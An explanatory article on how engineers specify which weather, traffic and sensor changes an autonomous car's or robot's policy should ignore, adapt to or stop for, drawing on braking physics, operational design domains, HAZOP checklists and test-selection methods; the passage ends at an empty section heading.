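# Specifying which changes in weather, traffic and sensors an autonomous agent should ignore

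## What it means for an agent to ignore a change

Autonomous agents, such as self-driving cars and robot arms, act on sensor readings, which change constantly. Rain starts, a row of parked cars appears along the kerb, or a workshop replaces a camera and mounts the new one three centimetres higher. Only some of these changes should alter what the agent does. The engineers who build the agent have to specify which ones, because they train it and later test it against that specification. Machine-learning researchers study this problem as robustness, invariance and generalisation. For road vehicles, it is also a matter of safety engineering and regulation.

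### One car on one wet road

A self-driving car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) along a straight rural road when rain begins. The car is the agent. The observation, o, is what its sensors deliver at a given moment, here one image from a forward camera. The policy, π, is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in current systems it is usually a trained neural network. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) uses a simple simulated example, in which the policy takes a camera frame and outputs a steering angle and a throttle value.

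A factor of variation is a feature of the world or the sensors that can differ between situations, such as rain rate, the number of parked cars or camera height. Mallak and Maalouf split the driving environment into five factors: rural or urban scene, season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. The effects of these factors are mixed together in a camera image. A little rain changes thousands of pixel values at once, and those changes aren't labeled as being caused by rain.

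"Rain is irrelevant" is not yet a claim that anyone could test. A usable version has four parts: the factor, the range over which it may change, the output that should stay put, and the tolerance, meaning how far that output may still move. For the car it might read: for rain of up to 10 mm per hour, on a straight road, the steering angle may differ by at most half a degree from the angle the policy would choose in the dry. (These figures are invented; real tolerances have to come from measurement.) In symbols:

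d(π(g(o)), π(o)) ≤ ε, for every g in G

The change g turns the dry image into an image of the same road at the same moment with rain added. G is the set of allowed changes, so it specifies both the factor and its range. π is the one output under discussion, d measures the distance between two values of that output, and ε is the tolerance. The words "on a straight road" limit which observations o the statement covers. A camera can't photograph the same road both wet and dry at the same moment, so engineers usually have to simulate g(o) or edit rain into the dry image.

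For a steering angle, d is the difference in degrees. Many policies instead output a probability distribution over actions. *What to Ignore, What to React* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robot arms, compares such distributions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as one distribution differs more from the other. This is not strictly a distance, because swapping the two distributions can change the value.

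The definition of the set G must also specify whether factors may change together. In Mallak and Maalouf's simulations, moving from rural to urban roads and switching from day to night each reduced the policies' success by about 31% on average. Making both changes at once reduced it by about 29%, but switching from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced it by 81%. A list that gives a range for each factor separately does not specify whether such combinations are allowed.

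A car that holds its wheel straight and its throttle fixed, whatever the camera shows, also satisfies the inequality, because its output never changes. So a specification must also require sensitivity, meaning that the output changes when a factor that matters changes. Peng and colleagues define a visually robust policy by both properties. Their training term for sensitivity rewards any difference between the two action distributions, up to a cap, and relies on the ordinary task reward to make that difference sensible. For a wet road, a designer would also want to specify that the car should slow down rather than speed up.

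### Why the speed must change

Lane paint does not move when it gets wet, so rain should not alter the lane the car detects, nor its steering on a straight road. Speed has to respond, because wet tyres grip less. On a level road the braking distance is

v² / (2μg₀)

where v is the speed, μ the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g₀ the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². (It follows from setting the car's kinetic energy, ½mv², equal to the work that friction does over the distance; the mass cancels.) At 25 m/s a friction of 0.7 gives about 45 m, and a friction of 0.4 gives about 80 m. A car whose speed ignores the rain would need some 35 m more road to stop. To stop within the original 45 m it would have to slow to about 19 m/s, or 68 km/h.

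The formula leaves out the distance the car travels before the brakes act, which does not depend on friction. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) report *Driver, Vehicle, and Roadway Characteristics Related to Driving in Wet Weather* gives human brake reaction times from 0.64 seconds for alerted drivers to over 3.5 seconds for others. At 25 m/s, a car travels 16 m in 0.64 seconds and almost 90 m in 3.5 seconds.

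The values 0.7 and 0.4 are illustrative, and the gap between them is fairly large. The lower value has some precedent in road engineering. A National Academies publication cites a 1966 study of 571 sites in Texas that recommended 0.40, measured at 30 miles per hour, as the minimum desirable friction. FHWA reports that as little as 0.002 inches of water, a twentieth of a millimetre, can reduce friction by 20 to 30%, and that cars without anti-lock brakes decelerate on wet pavement at an average of 13.8 ft/s², about 0.43 of gravity. Modern cars can brake much harder. In *Vehicle Deceleration Levels during Wet-to-Dry Transitions on an Asphalt Surface*, Ahrens, Arnold and colleagues (2026) braked two cars with anti-lock systems as hard as they could and measured averages of 0.90 and 0.96 of gravity in the dry, against 0.79 and 0.82 in the wet. At 25 m/s, those figures imply that a wet road adds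 five or six metres to the braking distance, rather than the 35 implied by the illustrative values. A specification can therefore safely state that wet roads lengthen braking distance, but the size of the increase depends on the tyres, the brakes and the surface.

The tests by Ahrens and colleagues also suggest that "rain" is the wrong name for the factor that governs speed. They braked on a road that was drying, and what counted was the water on the surface. Deceleration differed little or not at all among the three wettest conditions, which began at three quarters of the surface wet, and did not differ significantly between a fully dry road and one less than a quarter wet. A road can stay in the wet group after the sky has cleared. Falling drops matter to the camera and standing water matters to the brakes, and a specification with a single entry for rain runs the two together. (The plateau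 among the wet conditions probably ends somewhere. FHWA describes friction falling further as the water film thickens, most of all above 40 miles per hour, until the tyre can lose contact with the road.)

Research papers do not always distinguish between an agent's outputs, such as steering and speed. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) illustrates the intended setting for its method with an example in which the weather changes but driving behaviour and the physical dynamics stay the same. That is a fair description of steering on a straight road, but it is wrong for speed on a wet road, where both driving behaviour and the dynamics change.

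### Ignore, adapt, or stop

A designer can specify that an agent should ignore a change, adapt to it, or stop and hand over control. The same factor may require all three responses. In light rain, raindrops should not affect a car's steering, but the car should adapt its speed to the wet road. In a cloudburst, the sensors may detect too little for either response to be safe, in which case the car should stop and hand over control in an orderly way.

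*Handling change during operation*, Gadd's guidance from the University of Oxford, makes a similar division but starts from the sensors. Radar works in any light, so a radar-based system can ignore darkness. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, loses range as rain increases from 0 to 9 to 17 mm per hour. For changes that software can correct, Gadd describes networks that convert night or blizzard images into ones that are easier to process. For the rest, the system should at least detect that something has changed beyond what it can handle. Gadd's networks adapt the sensor data so that the driving can stay the same, which is a different sense of "adapting" from that of a car that adapts its driving by slowing on a wet road.

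Regulators have written the last response into law. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive while a human stays in the driver's seat. According to MarkLines, an automotive information service, the system must be able to hand the driving back safely and to stop if the driver does not respond. A fully driverless car has nobody to hand over to, so it can only stop or get help from outside the vehicle. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for such vehicles in June 2026, with common safety requirements and a shared validation method. When a car should give up depends on its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is designed to work.

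### Perception and action

The inequality above can apply to what the agent perceives or to what it does, and meeting it for one does not guarantee meeting it for the other. Rain may shift the detected lane edge by a few centimetres from frame to frame while the steering controller smooths out the wobble. Or the lane detector may hold steady while the part of the network that sets the speed reacts to every pass of the wiper. Many robustness methods train the network's internal representation of the image to stay the same under irrelevant changes. Peng and colleagues argue that this need not produce the desired behaviour in the actions, so they apply their requirement directly to the action distribution.

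Perception can also be too invariant. Suppose an engineer places one of Gadd's image converters in front of the whole driving system, so that every rainy frame looks dry. This helps the lane detector, but it also removes the sheen on the asphalt. If the module that chooses the speed has no other source for that information, it can no longer distinguish a wet road from a dry one. The two modules therefore need the same images processed differently.

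A policy like Mallak and Maalouf's has no separate lane output to inspect, so an evaluator can examine only its actions and their results. In their tests, shifts from dry weather to rain lowered success by about 7%, much less than nightfall did. They attribute the smaller drop to moderate rain leaving most structural cues in the image intact. A run counted as a success if the policy completed a stretch of simulated road without a failure that ended the run. A policy could steer rather differently in the rain and still complete the stretch, or complete it while driving too fast to have stopped for an obstacle.

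### Why training data do not settle the matter

A policy may not learn what to ignore from recorded driving alone, even with many recordings. Suppose every rainy recording in the training set comes from heavy traffic and every dry one from an open road. A simple policy that slows down when the surface is wet then fits the recordings as well as one that slows down when the traffic ahead is slow.

| Situation | In the training data? | Policy that watches the surface | Policy that watches the traffic | What the road requires |
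|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, open road | Yes | Keeps speed | Keeps speed | Keep speed |
| Wet, slow traffic | Yes | Slows | Slows | Slow |
| Wet, open road | No | Slows | Keeps speed | Slow |
| Dry, slow traffic | No | Keeps speed | Slows | Slow |

The policies behave differently only when the pairing breaks, and then each is dangerous in one of the two new situations. No score on recordings of the old kind could have revealed this. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the general point that the training objective is to minimise error on data from the familiar domain, which leaves performance outside that domain undetermined.

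D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how wide this freedom can be. They trained 50 image classifiers on the same photographs with the same procedure, varying only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of its accuracy on pixelated ones. The training procedure did not specify that pixelation should not matter, so its effect varied with the random seed.

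The data in that experiment did not show which cue was right, but sometimes the wrong cue fits the data better. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard driving example, a network that learns to brake by copying a human driver. If its image includes the dashboard, the network can learn to brake whenever the brake indicator is lit. This rule predicts the recorded braking very well but is useless on the road, because the light comes on as a result of braking. The paper also reproduces results by Wang and colleagues from a near-photorealistic video game. A policy that received the car's own past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Choosing between the two by prediction score would therefore have selected the worse driver.

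*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes the same failure in a more controlled experiment with a robot arm. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion appeared mostly with one background colour, and horizontal pulling went with white. When tested against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally regardless of whether a book lay on top, and it succeeded 44% of the time. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised the success rate to 84%.

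Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, give the problem a mathematical form. They divide the factors behind an observation into a task-relevant set u, which determines the correct action, and an irrelevant set v. A policy can go wrong in this way when u and v are not independent in the training data. For two data sets that share no values of either factor, with u and v independent inside each, the statistical link between them on a scale from 0 to 1 (the normalised mutual information) is

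4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety, measured as entropy in bits, of both factors within both data sets. With no variety at all, C is 0 and the link is perfect. If each factor takes two equally likely values in each data set, C is 4 and the link falls to 0.5. More variety weakens the link only relative to everything else that varies, however. The one bit of information that says which data set an example came from is still there, and to remove it the data sets have to overlap.

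An experiment by Xing and colleagues with a real robot arm supports this. They trained the arm on one task filmed from one camera position and a second task filmed from another. When asked for the second task from the first position, the arm did the first task. Success on such swapped pairings was 20%, and rose to 75% after they added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both positions. Adding variety can reduce success if the tasks share no viewpoints. In simulation, they went from two viewpoints to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and success on new pairings dropped to zero.

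Demonstrations with the third object helped because the researchers already knew that camera position should not decide the task. Methods that try to infer irrelevance from data also need assumptions. Bica and colleagues must assume that their training environments differ only in things that do not cause the expert's actions. For the car, recording people driving on wet, open roads would separate rain from traffic, but FHWA notes that some drivers slow down in the wet while others keep their speed or even increase it. A policy that copies them all would learn that a wet road matters to speed only some of the time.

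## Listing the conditions an agent will meet

Developers have to list rain as a condition before they can decide that it should not affect steering. For road vehicles, the list usually starts from the operational design domain (ODD). The international standard ISO 34501 defines the ODD's conditions broadly, including limits on weather, place and time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. For instance, a motorway system might require lane markings and the absence of pedestrians.

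The ODD also determines when the car may drive itself. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) note in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* that many markets, including Germany, require a system to comply with its ODD. The system should refuse to engage outside its ODD, and should promptly begin a safe fallback if conditions leave the ODD during a trip.

### Dividing up a road scene

Engineers usually start an ODD from a taxonomy, a tree of conditions with general headings at the top and specific ones below. The taxonomy gives companies and authorities a shared vocabulary. The tree in ISO 34503 has three main branches: scenery (roads, lanes, junctions), environmental conditions (weather, fog, particles in the air) and dynamic elements (traffic).

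The German research project PEGASUS divided the scene into six layers instead. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) calls this the most widely adopted structured model for scenario-based testing. The examples in the right-hand column apply the layers to the wet rural road from the previous section.

| Layer | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road geometry | A straight road with two lanes |
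| 2 | Road furniture and traffic rules | A 90 km/h sign |
| 3 | Temporary modifications | Roadworks that narrow one lane |
| 4 | Moving objects | A tractor ahead |
| 5 | Environmental conditions | Rain at dusk |
| 6 | Digital information | A roadworks warning sent by radio |

The two schemes classify some conditions differently. Shinde and colleagues put road surface friction in layer 5, alongside the weather, whereas ISO 34503 puts the road surface under scenery. A team that uses the ISO tree and varies only the environmental branch could therefore simulate rain on a road that stays dry, and would learn nothing about how the car's speed responds to a wet road.

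Taxonomies also grow as engineers add detail. Ünal and colleagues extended part of ISO 34503 to 232 concepts to test whether vision-language models can recognise them in photographs. Only 12 are weather conditions, while 96 are scenery elements, 55 are road markings, 27 are signs, and 42 are circumstances that could cause trouble, such as a sign that has become hard to read.

### One entry for rain

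*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) shows part of the ISO 34503 tree, with bounds of 2.5 and 7.6 mm per hour on the rain entry. Weather observers commonly use the same figures to separate light, moderate and heavy rain.

Suppose the car's designers include only light and moderate rain in the ODD. Rain at 5 mm per hour is then inside the ODD, and rain at 9 mm per hour, one of the rates at which Gadd describes lidar losing range, is outside. The invented steering requirement in the previous section ran up to 10 mm per hour. The part above 7.6 mm per hour would have no use, because the car should already be stopping or handing over control. A requirement that ended at 5 mm per hour would be worse, because the car would have to drive in rain between 5 and 7.6 mm per hour with no stated limit on how far the steering may move.

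The bounds suit weather reporting, but there's no reason why a given camera should stop detecting the lane at 7.6 mm per hour. A car also has no rain gauge, so it has to estimate the rate from a wiper sensor or from the images, and near the bound it will sometimes place the rate on the wrong side.

### Conditions nobody thought of

A restrictive ODD contains only the conditions it lists, while a permissive ODD contains every condition it doesn't exclude. The two can describe the same set of known conditions, and Skoglund and colleagues point out that default values and templates can reproduce a permissive list inside a restrictive one. They differ on conditions that nobody considered, which only the permissive ODD includes.

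Suppose a farmer burns stubble and smoke drifts across the road. If the car has a restrictive ODD that doesn't list smoke, it is outside its domain and should stop or hand over control. Under a permissive ODD that doesn't exclude smoke, the car is still inside its domain and has to drive on, although nobody has tested it in smoke. The restrictive form is the safer default, but it also makes the car stop for harmless conditions missing from the list, such as a haze of pollen.

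I don't think a purely restrictive list is possible, though.

In practice, a restrictive list limits the values of the attributes it names and lets every other attribute vary freely. Every scene has endless features, such as the colour of the barns or the shape of the clouds, and the car would never drive if each unlisted feature put the scene outside the ODD. A list that has an entry for particles in the air and admits only fog excludes smoke, but a list with no such entry allows smoke, just as a permissive list would. Leaving an attribute off the list therefore treats it as irrelevant without anyone having considered whether it is.

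### An ODD that a computer can check

Most ODDs are written in ordinary language, which test software can't read. Skoglund and colleagues wrote theirs in Pkl, a configuration language that Apple developed. The lane class in the example below condenses part of their code, and the weather class is an invented addition in the same form.

```
const speed_limit_global = 30.0

class Lane {
  width: Float(isBetween(2.7, 3.2)) = 2.7
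  speed_limit: Float(isBetween(0, speed_limit_global))
  direction: "right_hand_travel" | "left_hand_travel"
}

class Weather {
  rain_rate: Float(isBetween(0, 7.6))  // mm per hour
}
```

Each line gives an attribute, its type and the values it may take. The lane width must lie between 2.7 and 3.2 metres and defaults to 2.7. The other attributes have no default, so the engineer must fill them in. When Skoglund and colleagues entered a speed limit of 31, the software rejected the ODD and reported the constraint the value broke. A rain rate of 9 would fail in the same way.

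If an attribute has a default value, an engineer who forgets to set it gets no warning. The lane width, for example, defaults to 2.7 metres, whereas a missing rain rate produces an error message. Skoglund and colleagues therefore recommend setting safety-critical attributes explicitly.

The software checks the document against its template, but the template can be wrong. For example, the printed code gives no unit for the speed limit, so 30 could mean 30 km/h or 30 m/s, which is more than three times as fast. Skoglund and colleagues describe their work as a first proof of concept that may contain errors or lack elements. They found matching the code to the taxonomy's concepts harder than the Pkl syntax. They leave checking the conditions while the car is driving to future work.

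### Searching for what can go wrong with vision

An ODD mostly describes the car's surroundings, so engineers need another source for changes to the car itself, such as a camera that a workshop mounts three centimetres higher. One source is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which according to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) dates from the 1970s and is widespread in the process industries. Analysts take a parameter of the process, say the flow in a pipe, and combine it with short guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For each combination, they work out what it could mean and what harm could follow.

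Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They modelled vision as a flow of information in which light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, meets objects and reaches a camera, whose data an algorithm interprets. Anything that causes information to be lost along the way counts as a hazard. They divided this chain into seven locations and described them with 52 parameters, such as an object's texture, position and reflectance. They also added ten guide words for space and time, such as "in front of / behind" and "faster / slower", to the seven standard ones.

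That makes 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. At least three authors covered each location, and the work took a year. Some combinations made no sense and others had several meanings, so the result was 947 entries.

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used the checklist to choose image changes that a vision system should withstand. They then measured with human participants how strong those changes may be. They count 1,470 entries in the checklist, probably because their version gives each risk its own number. They kept 954 and dropped the rest, which concern the algorithm, the number of observers or the passage of time, because altering a single image cannot represent these.

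Entry 45 of the annotated *CV-HAZOP Checklist* combines a light source, the parameter "position" and the guide word "in front of". It describes a light source in the camera's view, with the risk that part of the image is overexposed. On the rural road, this could be a low sun after the rain. An engineer can add such glare to an ordinary photograph, so the entry passes the filter, and the brightness and area of the glare become factors with ranges. The entry does not specify how the car should respond. The steering should stay the same if the lane edges remain visible beside the glare, but the car should slow down or stop if the glare hides the road, because it no longer has the information it needs to steer.

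Entry 129 combines "intensity" and "temporal periodic" with a light source. It describes a lamp that flickers out of step with the camera's exposures, so the brightness differs from one image to the next. Some LED traffic lights flicker like this, and a short exposure can make a signal that is on look dark. Hu and colleagues' rule excludes this entry because it involves time. That is reasonable for software that classifies single photographs, but a car receives a stream of images, so a designer who used the 954 entries for driving would have to restore this one.

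*Test data for dependable computer vision applications* reports that data sets for stereo vision (judging distance with two cameras) mostly cover standard situations and contain few of the hazards on the checklist, and that algorithms do significantly worse where those hazards occur. The method still depends on the people who apply it. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* notes that there is no systematic procedure for adapting the guide words to a new field, and that the number of deviations can become very large.

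### Counting the combinations

Suppose the designers choose ten factors and divide each into four levels, such as no, light, moderate or heavy rain. That gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible conditions. Testing each one for a minute in simulation would take about two years of driving time.

Engineers usually reduce the number of tests with pairwise testing, in which every level of each factor occurs at least once with every level of every other factor. Ten factors with four levels each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, which gives 720 combinations to cover. One test covers 45 of them, so at least 16 tests are necessary. In practice, a few dozen are enough.

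Such a set would include the combination of summer and night that was so damaging in Mallak and Maalouf's simulations, but it isn't guaranteed to include any particular combination of three levels. There are 120 × 64 = 7,680 of those, and each test covers 120, so 30 tests cover fewer than half. If a policy fails only when the road is wet, the sky is dark and a car with bright headlights approaches, pairwise testing may miss the failure.

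Pairwise sets also don't account for how often conditions occur. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows why frequency matters, using the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs. At the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, its accuracy is 90.7%.

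His remedy is to attach probabilities to the ODD. Engineers first enter how often each condition occurs by itself, which weather services can often supply. Then they enter the dependencies. One of his is that snow never falls when it is warm:

P(snow | warm or hot) = 0

Suppose the weather is warm 60% of the time and snow falls 5% of the time. If the two were independent, 3% of the test cases would have snow in warm weather. Constraining snow to cold weather removes those cases and moves their probability to cases with snow in cold weather. Snow then falls in 12.5% of cold weather and still in 5% of all weather. A curve with some noise around it represents looser dependencies, such as temperature rising towards midday. An algorithm then searches for a joint distribution that keeps the individual frequencies and stays as close as possible to the curve. Test cases drawn from that distribution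 have roughly the mix of conditions the agent will meet.

The number of tests now depends on the failure rate and the precision wanted:

n ≥ (z / d)² p̂

Here p̂ is the measured failure rate, d is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring a failure rate of one in a thousand to within half that value takes about 15,400 tests. The formula does not include the number of factors, so a longer list does not by itself require more tests.

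Random draws will usually miss rare conditions, however. A combination that occurs once in 100,000 situations has about a 14% chance of turning up in 15,400 tests. An average can also hide poor performance on one group. Wiesbrock imagines a railway system that is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses people with dark skin twice as often as the limit allows, but still meets the limit on average because it almost never misses people with light skin. He proposes testing each group against the limit separately, by fixing the condition of interest and drawing everything else from the probabilities that apply under that condition. Designers of the car could do the same for moderate rain at night.

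So far Wiesbrock has demonstrated the modelling on a simplified railway with weather, tracks, signals and a few crossing cars. He reports that in earlier experiments even rough statistical models did better than combinatorial selection. He has yet to test the approach in detail on a specific AI system and compare the results with those of conventional methods.

### From conditions to behaviour

Even if its list of conditions is complete, an ODD that admits rain up to 7.6 mm per hour only requires the car to drive safely in that rain. It does not specify that the car should slow down but keep its steering unchanged. Shinde and colleagues, at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, identify this gap between the conditions in which a system may operate and what it must demonstrably do in them.

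They try to close it with 21 behavioural competencies: eight for highways, eight for towns and five for hubs (depots where vehicles queue and dock). Each competency combines a behaviour, such as changing lanes, with a set of conditions and criteria for success. A label also shows whether the behaviour involves steering, speed or both, a distinction between outputs that an ODD does not make. The description of each behaviour includes its trigger, what the system must detect, how to measure success, and an "ODD Sensitivity" field, which records how the conditions alter the requirements.

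The paper's worked example is a lane change at night, in rain, on a highway with 3.6-metre lanes and a friction coefficient of 0.6. Another vehicle cuts into the target lane with a time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) of 1.5 seconds. The sensitivity field raises the minimum time to collision in rain, darkness or fog, by 20% in this example. The paper leaves the minimum as a symbol, but if it were 2 seconds in good conditions, it would become 2.4 seconds, and the car would have to wait.

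The 20% is illustrative, but the braking formula gives a rough check on it. Ignoring reaction time, braking to remove a closing speed Δv requires a time to collision of at least Δv / (2μg₀). If the friction coefficient μ falls from 0.7 to 0.6, that minimum rises by 17%, so a 20% increase leaves little margin for darkness.

Testing each behaviour under every combination of conditions also multiplies the number of tests. With the ten factors above, 21 behaviours would give about 22 million combinations. Shinde and colleagues know of no published measure of how well a set of tests covers these combinations. They present the taxonomy as an illustration rather than a standard.

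The taxonomy covers irrelevant factors only indirectly. Its sensitivity field records what should change with the conditions, so a reader has to infer what should stay the same from what the field omits. That inference is unsafe, because a factor may be missing only because nobody considered it. Shinde and colleagues write out three behaviours in full: the lane change, the left turn across oncoming traffic, and docking. A designer would look under lane keeping for a statement that moderate rain leaves the steering unchanged, but lane keeping has only a line in their table, which marks it as a steering task that affects safety and comfort.

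## Asking labellers, users and language models what can be ignored

If a taxonomy doesn't state that moderate rain should leave the steering unchanged, that judgement has to come from somewhere else. It can't come from recorded driving alone, because policies that ignore different things can fit the same recordings. Researchers have therefore asked labellers who study recorded traffic, people who use a robot, and language models what an agent can ignore.

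### Labelling recorded traffic

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked labellers which road users in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset affect a self-driving car. They defined a road user as non-causal, or irrelevant, if deleting it would leave the car's true path unchanged. Deletion is easy because the dataset stores traffic as tracked objects on a map, so the software only has to mark one track as invalid. Deleting a cyclist from a camera image would also require painting in the street behind.

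The labellers watched 20-second segments in a three-dimensional view and marked the relevant road users, who are fewer than the irrelevant ones and usually closer to the car. Their instructions were to mark any road user whose presence would influence a human driver in any way, including through its likely next action, and to mark doubtful cases too. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as causal if at least one of them marked it.

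On average, 13% of the road users in a scene were causal. Causal road users were an average of 28 metres from the car, compared with 49 metres for all road users. Cyclists were the most likely to be causal, followed by vehicles and then pedestrians. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that this is because cyclists share the road with the car, while many vehicles are parked and many pedestrians stay on the pavement.

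The labellers disagreed fairly often. Of the causal road users, 24% had been chosen by only one of the five labellers, so a majority vote would have reclassified at least those as irrelevant. The any-one-of-five rule is deliberately cautious. If each labeller independently overlooked a relevant road user 30% of the time (an invented figure), all five would overlook the same one only 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time.

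Some of the labellers' mistakes can't be independent, however, because the task itself produces them, so adding more labellers would not fix them. Roelofs and colleagues did not expect labellers to reason about chains of influence. If the car follows a queue of five vehicles, they expected labellers to mark only the vehicle directly ahead, although the car will also have to slow down if the first vehicle brakes.

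### How far the forecasts moved

The researchers then tested models that forecast the car's path from the map and the tracks of the road users. Each model produces six candidate paths, and its error is the average distance between the car's actual path and the closest candidate. They deleted every non-causal road user and measured how much this error changed in each scene, counting rises and falls alike.

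| Model | Error with everyone present | Average change, all non-causal removed | Change relative to error | Average change, fewer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.141 m | 37.5% | 0.062 m |
| Scene Transformer, marginal | 0.250 m | 0.067 m | 26.8% | 0.023 m |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.101 m | 25.7% | 0.042 m |
| MultiPath++, all road users | 0.900 m | 0.226 m | 25.1% | 0.103 m |
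| Scene Transformer, all, joint | 0.493 m | 0.170 m | 34.5% | 0.051 m |
| Scene Transformer, all, marginal | 0.305 m | 0.081 m | 26.6% | 0.025 m |

The models in the last three rows learned to forecast every road user, while the others learned to forecast only the car. A joint model forecasts the road users together, and a marginal model forecasts each one separately. For the last column, the researchers removed only as many non-causal road users as there were causal ones in the scene.

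Average error over the whole dataset rose by only one to five centimetres, but increases and decreases cancel in that average. MultiPath++, for example, became more accurate in 43% of the scenes after the deletion. Roelofs and colleagues therefore measured the change scene by scene. Most scenes changed by less than 10 centimetres, but a few changed by more than a metre, and some by as much as eight metres. In one of these, MultiPath++ predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road after the irrelevant traffic was deleted.

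Even the scene-by-scene measure can miss a shift, because the error stays the same if the closest candidate moves from 40 centimetres left of the true path to 40 centimetres right of it. Roelofs and colleagues therefore added a measure that compares the two sets of candidate paths directly. They draw both sets on a grid of half-metre squares and divide the number of squares that both sets cover by the number that either covers. A value of 1 means the two sets cover the same squares. The measure leaves out speed, so it can't show whether the car would have braked.

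The shifts may have several causes. A model may have learned an accidental pattern, such as a link between a turn and the number of cars in a distant car park. It may use other vehicles to infer where the road is, although it also receives a map. Or it may have seen few nearly empty scenes in training. If 13% of 40 road users are causal, deleting all the others leaves only about five.

### Judged singly, removed together

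Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, object that the labellers judged road users one at a time, whereas the test removes them in groups. Suppose two pedestrians stand in front of the car. If only one leaves, the car still has to wait, so neither makes a difference alone, but if both leave, the car should drive on. A forecast that changes when both are removed is correct, but the benchmark would count the change as a failure of robustness.

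Whether this happens depends on how labellers read their instructions, which define a road user as non-causal if a human driver "would drive the same regardless of whether the agent is there". Taken literally, that makes both pedestrians non-causal. But labellers are also told to mark anyone who influences the driver in any way, and most people would probably mark both pedestrians on that basis. Roelofs and colleagues knew of the problem, and use the same example to criticise software that ranks road users by removing them one at a time.

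To measure group effects, Rahimi and colleagues simulated pedestrians, because a simulator can replay a scene with anyone removed. The effect of removing a group R is

E(R) = ‖y − y_R‖

where y is the path of the pedestrian under study in the full scene, y_R is that pedestrian's path without the group, and the bars stand for the average distance between the two. When they removed more than two individually irrelevant neighbours together, the path often changed.

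Rahimi and colleagues also tested six forecasting models by removing one pedestrian at a time. The models' average error in estimating a neighbour's effect was 0.02 to 0.05 for irrelevant neighbours and 0.33 to 0.72 for directly relevant ones. They conclude that such models are already fairly robust to irrelevant neighbours, and that their larger weakness is underestimating the effect of relevant ones, especially those whose influence passes through somebody else. Part of the gap comes from the measure, though, because irrelevant neighbours have almost no true effect, so a model that ignored everybody would score almost perfectly on that category.

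Their objection to the labelling procedure is sound, but we can't tell from their data how much the problem alters the driving results. In their main simulated dataset, about 64% of the people in a scene directly affect the pedestrian under study, compared with 13% of road users in the Waymo scenes. Removing fewer road users produces much smaller shifts in the Waymo data, as the last column of the table shows. This could be because road users who don't matter individually do matter as a group, or because the models cope badly with empty streets. Someone would have to ask labellers about groups to tell which explanation is right.

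### The parked van

Whether a car can ignore a parked vehicle depends partly on what the vehicle might hide. In a hypothetical case, a car drives through a town at 50 km/h and a van is parked at the kerb. The van doesn't move and leaves the lane clear, so the car shouldn't change its steering. It doesn't need to change its speed either, unless the van might be hiding somebody about to cross.

Suppose a pedestrian behind the van would become visible when the car is 12 metres away, and the brakes act half a second later. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, the car needs 7 metres for the delay and 14 for braking. At 50 km/h it would reach the pedestrian while still travelling at about 40 km/h. To stop within 12 metres, its speed v has to satisfy

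0.5v + v² / (2μg₀) ≤ 12

which gives about 35 km/h. If the road is wet and the coefficient is 0.4, the limit falls to about 29 km/h.

| Where the van stands | Steering | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| In a fenced yard beside the road | Ignore | Ignore |
| At the kerb, clear of the lane, with a pavement behind it | Ignore | Slow down |
| At the kerb and partly in the lane | Steer around it | Slow down |

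Labellers might disagree about the van at the kerb. Their instructions mention what a road user is likely to do, but the van will do nothing, and there may be no pedestrian behind it. A cautious labeller could still mark the van because a careful driver would slow down beside it, and one mark is enough under the any-one-of-five rule. If the labeller imagines a driver who wouldn't slow down, the label will reflect that driver's habit.

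Another rule, which needs no labels, would remove everything that stands still. Roelofs and colleagues tested this with a threshold of 0.1 metres of movement. But the rule would remove the van in all three rows of the table, and they point out that some static road users are causal.

A recording makes the problem harder to see. If nobody stepped out and the recorded driver kept to 50 km/h, the van seems to have had no effect. If the driver slowed down, an engineer who deletes the van but keeps the recorded speed as the correct answer would require the car to slow down beside an empty kerb. How much of the pavement the car can't see is therefore a better factor to list for speed than the number of parked cars, just as standing water is a better factor than rain for braking.

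### Asking the user after a failure

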